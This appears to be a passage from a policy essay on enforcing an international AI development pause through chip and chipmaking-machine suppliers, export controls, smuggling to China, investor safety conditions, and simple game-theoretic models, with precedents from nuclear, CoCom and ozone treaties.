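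A country that specialises in robots or hospital software has little reason to break a pause, and may even welcome the extra time to adapt. A shared laboratory that trains large models could become the next rival, even if its founders wanted only independence. The effect of access deals is harder to judge, because during a pause a country that relies on American models would lose some of the improvements it expected.

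MIRI wants to bring such countries into the agreement. Members could use shared computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical support and help them pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and lose access to advanced chips. These measures aim to make joining more attractive than staying outside, in the terms of d'Aspremont and colleagues. Early members would carry the heaviest burden, because they would have the most outsiders to watch and the fewest partners to help. MIRI therefore expects the United States, China and other large economies to join first.

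For now, the United States and China are competing for members instead of recruiting them together. Brookings describes Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and computing power, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. Reuters reported in August that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling governments that signing Pax Silica was incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's, but could not establish whether the department would send it. Such a policy would make it harder for a middle power to work with both sides, which a jointly enforced pause would require.

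## Using suppliers to enforce restraint

A supplier that could undermine a pause by selling to outsiders could also protect it by refusing to sell. A country that broke the pause or stayed out of it would find it much harder to race without advanced chips. But the supplier loses money by refusing, and an excluded country will pay more to any supplier still willing to sell to it.

### When withholding pays

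Suppose the countries in a pause pay a chip maker b every year that it sells nothing to outsiders. A single forbidden sale would earn it g, and the payments would then stop for good. The *discount factor*, δ, is what 1 received next year is worth today. The condition for the chip maker to keep its word comes from the general theory of repeated games, not from work on AI:

1. If it withholds every year, it gets b + δb + δ²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − δ).
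2. If it sells, it gets g now and nothing later.
3. It therefore withholds if b/(1 − δ) is at least g, which means that δ must be at least 1 − b/g.

If g is 10 and b is 2, δ must be at least 0.8. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91. It values the payments at 22, so it turns down the 10.

The compensation could be cash, military protection or permission to sell to everyone else. Penalties also help because they make cheating less profitable. A 50% chance of a fine of 5 cuts g to 7.5, and a δ of 0.73 is then enough.

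Repeated dealings matter because a supplier that cheats loses future payments. If it sees a 15 per cent chance each year that the arrangement will collapse anyway, its δ falls from 0.91 to 0.77, and it sells. A fixed end date has a similar effect. With δ at 0.91 and payments of 2 a year, the supplier would turn down 10 only if it expected at least seven years of payments, so it would not honour a three-year pause. The paying countries could instead hold the money back and pay about 13.3 at the end of the three years, which is worth 10 at the start.

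Shipments must also be visible. Suppose the supplier can make a secret sale worth 10 every year and still collect its payments until someone notices. For restraint to hold, δ must be at least 0.83 if detection takes one year and at least 0.91 if it takes two. The supplier in the example falls just short of the second threshold.

The arrangement is cheapest when there are few suppliers, because any one of them could equip the outsider, so each must be paid. Each supplier needs a δ of 0.9 if two share the 2 a year, and 0.95 if four share it. A single new supplier that refuses to join can end the arrangement. Once it sells to the outsider, the paying countries get nothing for their money and stop paying, and the original suppliers start selling too. The arrangement also attracts such newcomers, because an outsider that nobody else will supply pays well.

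### Three precedents

Governments have organised suppliers in this way before, for nuclear equipment, for military technology and for chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Arrangement | What members gave up | Who cheated or worked around it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Sales of the most sensitive nuclear equipment, and later most nuclear sales to countries without full inspections | A Pakistani network outside the group | Pakistan built a bomb, and the network sold technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea |
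| CoCom, 1950 to 1994 | Sales of strategic technology to communist countries | Companies in Japan and Norway | American sanctions and stricter national laws |
| Montreal Protocol, since 1987 | Trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty | Smugglers in the 1990s, and factories in eastern China in the 2010s | Every country joined, and emissions fell again after China enforced its ban |

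The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. France gave up a contract to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. But the engineer A. Q. Khan had already taken uranium centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology abroad, so a customer the group had tried to exclude became a supplier. The group has no penalties and decides by consensus. In 2008 it exempted India from its inspection rule at America's request.

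CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, came closest to paying its members, because an American law of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Breaches could take years to detect. In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine delivered milling machines to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, with controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. The affair became public in 1987, and Congress imposed sanctions the following year. CoCom closed after the Cold War, when its members no longer had a common enemy.

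The Montreal Protocol limited trade with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. A fund also helps poorer members with their costs. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, an advantage that a pause in AI would lack. Of the three, the nuclear case is the closest to AI, since a few determined buyers wanted the technology for strategic reasons. Nuclear controls probably delayed Pakistan but did not stop it.

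### Chips and the machines that make them

Suppliers of chipmaking machines fit the condition better than suppliers of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It ships a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, and customers depend on its engineers to keep them running. ASML has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government has not licensed the export. It sells older types of machine there, and China accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024, so a complete ban would be expensive for the company.

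Scher also identifies chip-design software companies and chip factories as places to check. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell the main design software, and the few factories that make advanced chips can see what their customers have designed. However, Scher's list of these factories includes SMIC, which is Chinese, so outsiders could not cut off China's entire supply.

Finished chips are much easier to move. The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly equal to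 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the rule's measure. Data centres that already provide more have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

For most of 2026, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell some of its older H200 chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Nvidia's interim chief executive put licensed sales to China of that generation of chips at $2.4 billion in the third quarter. She said in mid-November that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. If the tariff covered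 all of those sales, it raised about $600 million in three months for the government responsible for restricting them.

### Smuggling and Nvidia's testimony

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

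The controls still have some effect despite smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If smuggled chips added half as much again, the share would be roughly 8 per cent, and rented chips would raise it further. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

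Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how hard it is to follow a chip after its sale. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that two U.S. buyers have Chinese owners.

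On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first such acknowledgement. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps locate its chips.

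If Huang's account is right, the weak point is the resellers. Nvidia has decades of future business to lose, but a shell company that plans to close after one shipment has a discount factor near zero. It would need a payment of 10 to turn down a sale worth 10, and someone can always set up another shell company. Governments could hold the manufacturer liable for what its resellers do, which would give it a reason to watch them. Tracking would also help by shortening the time a secret sale goes unnoticed.

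Nvidia has made no commitment to withhold chips for the sake of safety. It signed September's voluntary White House accord, but the accord does not oblige it to stop supplying a developer that fails one of the accord's audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly when he announced the accord. Faster construction would increase Nvidia's sales.

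A stronger accord could make chip deliveries depend on passing the audit. Every American developer relies on a small number of chip suppliers, so the threat would be serious. The suppliers would have to act together, since a developer refused by Nvidia could turn to AMD or Google's chips. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer would raise antitrust problems unless the government required it.

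### Making money conditional on safety

Investors could in principle do the same with money. Banks that adopt the Equator Principles, which began in 2003, already do something similar. They agree to finance large projects, such as dams and mines, only if the borrower meets environmental and social standards.

There are few examples in AI, and they show how quickly a careful funder can lose its influence. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, largely to gain a say in how it handled safety, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which no longer needed the foundation's money. The foundation's head left the board in 2021.

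Large investors have also set conditions that favour commercial goals. OpenAI originally limited how much its investors could earn, partly to keep profit from overriding its mission. When SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in 2025, it kept the right to put in less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October and dropped the limit. The episode shows that a condition on funding can change how a developer is organised, and a safety-minded investor of the same size could use such conditions to require restraint.

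A developer will accept a supplier's safety condition only if it is worth more than it costs. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion, and a lender will cut the interest rate by 0.05 percentage points if the developer passes a safety test. The discount is worth $5 million a year. If the test delays a new model by a month and the delay costs $100 million, the developer will borrow elsewhere. The lender would have to cut the rate by one percentage point to cover that cost within a year.

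An investor with shares in several developers could demand the same test from all of them, so no developer would fall behind the others by accepting. Abu Dhabi's MGX could try this, but it has announced no such condition. Other investors could also replace its money, as Microsoft replaced Open Philanthropy's. Safety conditions are therefore most likely to work when money is scarce or most large investors adopt them together.

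### Home-made substitutes

Withholding chips gives the excluded country a reason to make its own. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) argues that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) cites analysts who say Beijing let some companies buy the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

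China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so the controls explain only part of its effort. How much that part matters depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a country can import 100 units of chips a year and makes 20 itself, and its own output grows by 20 per cent a year. If suppliers cut it off, its output grows by 60 per cent a year instead.

| Year | Chips with imports | Chips without imports |
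|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 129 | 51 |
| 5 | 141 | 131 |
| 6 | 150 | 210 |
| 8 | 172 | 537 |

In this invented example, if suppliers withhold chips, the country gets fewer chips for five years than it otherwise would, and more after that. In the eighth year, its total since the start overtakes what it would have been without the withholding. Withholding chips would therefore support a three-year pause but could backfire in a ten-year one, unless suppliers also withheld the machines needed to expand production.

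### A supplier whose own government is racing

American export controls apply to China and not to American developers, so for now they protect America's lead rather than enforce a pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that America must win the AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). China has little reason to accept a system of restraint run by its rival.

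Washington also weighs the controls against its other aims. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A government that relaxes its controls to improve relations acts like a supplier that sells when offered a high enough price.

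One answer is to give the decision to a body that both powers run, with help from supplier countries that are not trying to build the most advanced AI themselves, such as the Netherlands. The same records of chip sales could reveal cheating by either power. But these supplier countries depend on American technology and protection, and some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would therefore need proof that the supplier countries would cut off an American company too.

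### How an expected enforcer changes the rivals

Countries that expect outsiders to intervene may bargain differently from the start. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models a challenger that can secretly arm before it negotiates with a leader over a prize. The leader offers a share, and the challenger accepts or fights.

Suppose the prize is 100. War would give an armed challenger 30 and the leader 50, with the other 20 destroyed. An unarmed challenger would get 10 from war, so it accepts an offer of 10, while an armed one accepts nothing less than 30. The leader doesn't know whether the challenger has armed. If it were sure the challenger had, it would offer 30, and the challenger could save the cost of arming. If it were sure the challenger had not, it would offer 10, and the challenger would gain by arming. In equilibrium,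 the challenger therefore arms only some of the time, and the leader sometimes offers 30 and sometimes 10. The last column adds inspectors who have a one-in-four chance of revealing whether the challenger has armed.

| Cost of arming | Chance that the challenger arms | Chance of a low offer | Chance of war | Chance of war with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
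| 15 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Above 20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Making arms more expensive does not reduce arming until the cost exceeds 20, the most a challenger can gain by arming. Below that, the leader responds to the higher cost by making low offers more often, which restores the challenger's reason to arm. War becomes more likely because armed challengers reject those offers. Inspections reduce the risk of war at every cost in the table where that risk exists, because they reduce guesswork about whether the challenger has armed.

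For AI, this suggests that a leaky chip embargo, which mainly makes secret projects more expensive, could make a settlement harder to reach without making them rarer. A nearly complete embargo, or a leaky one combined with inspections, should do better.

That is an extrapolation from a model of war. Meirowitz and colleagues treat outside intervention as a change in costs and payoffs, not as a choice by a supplier with profits of its own. Their model also has only two rivals and no catastrophe that would harm both. A chip embargo limits how much a country can build as well as raising its costs, so even a leaky one could slow a secret project without preventing it.
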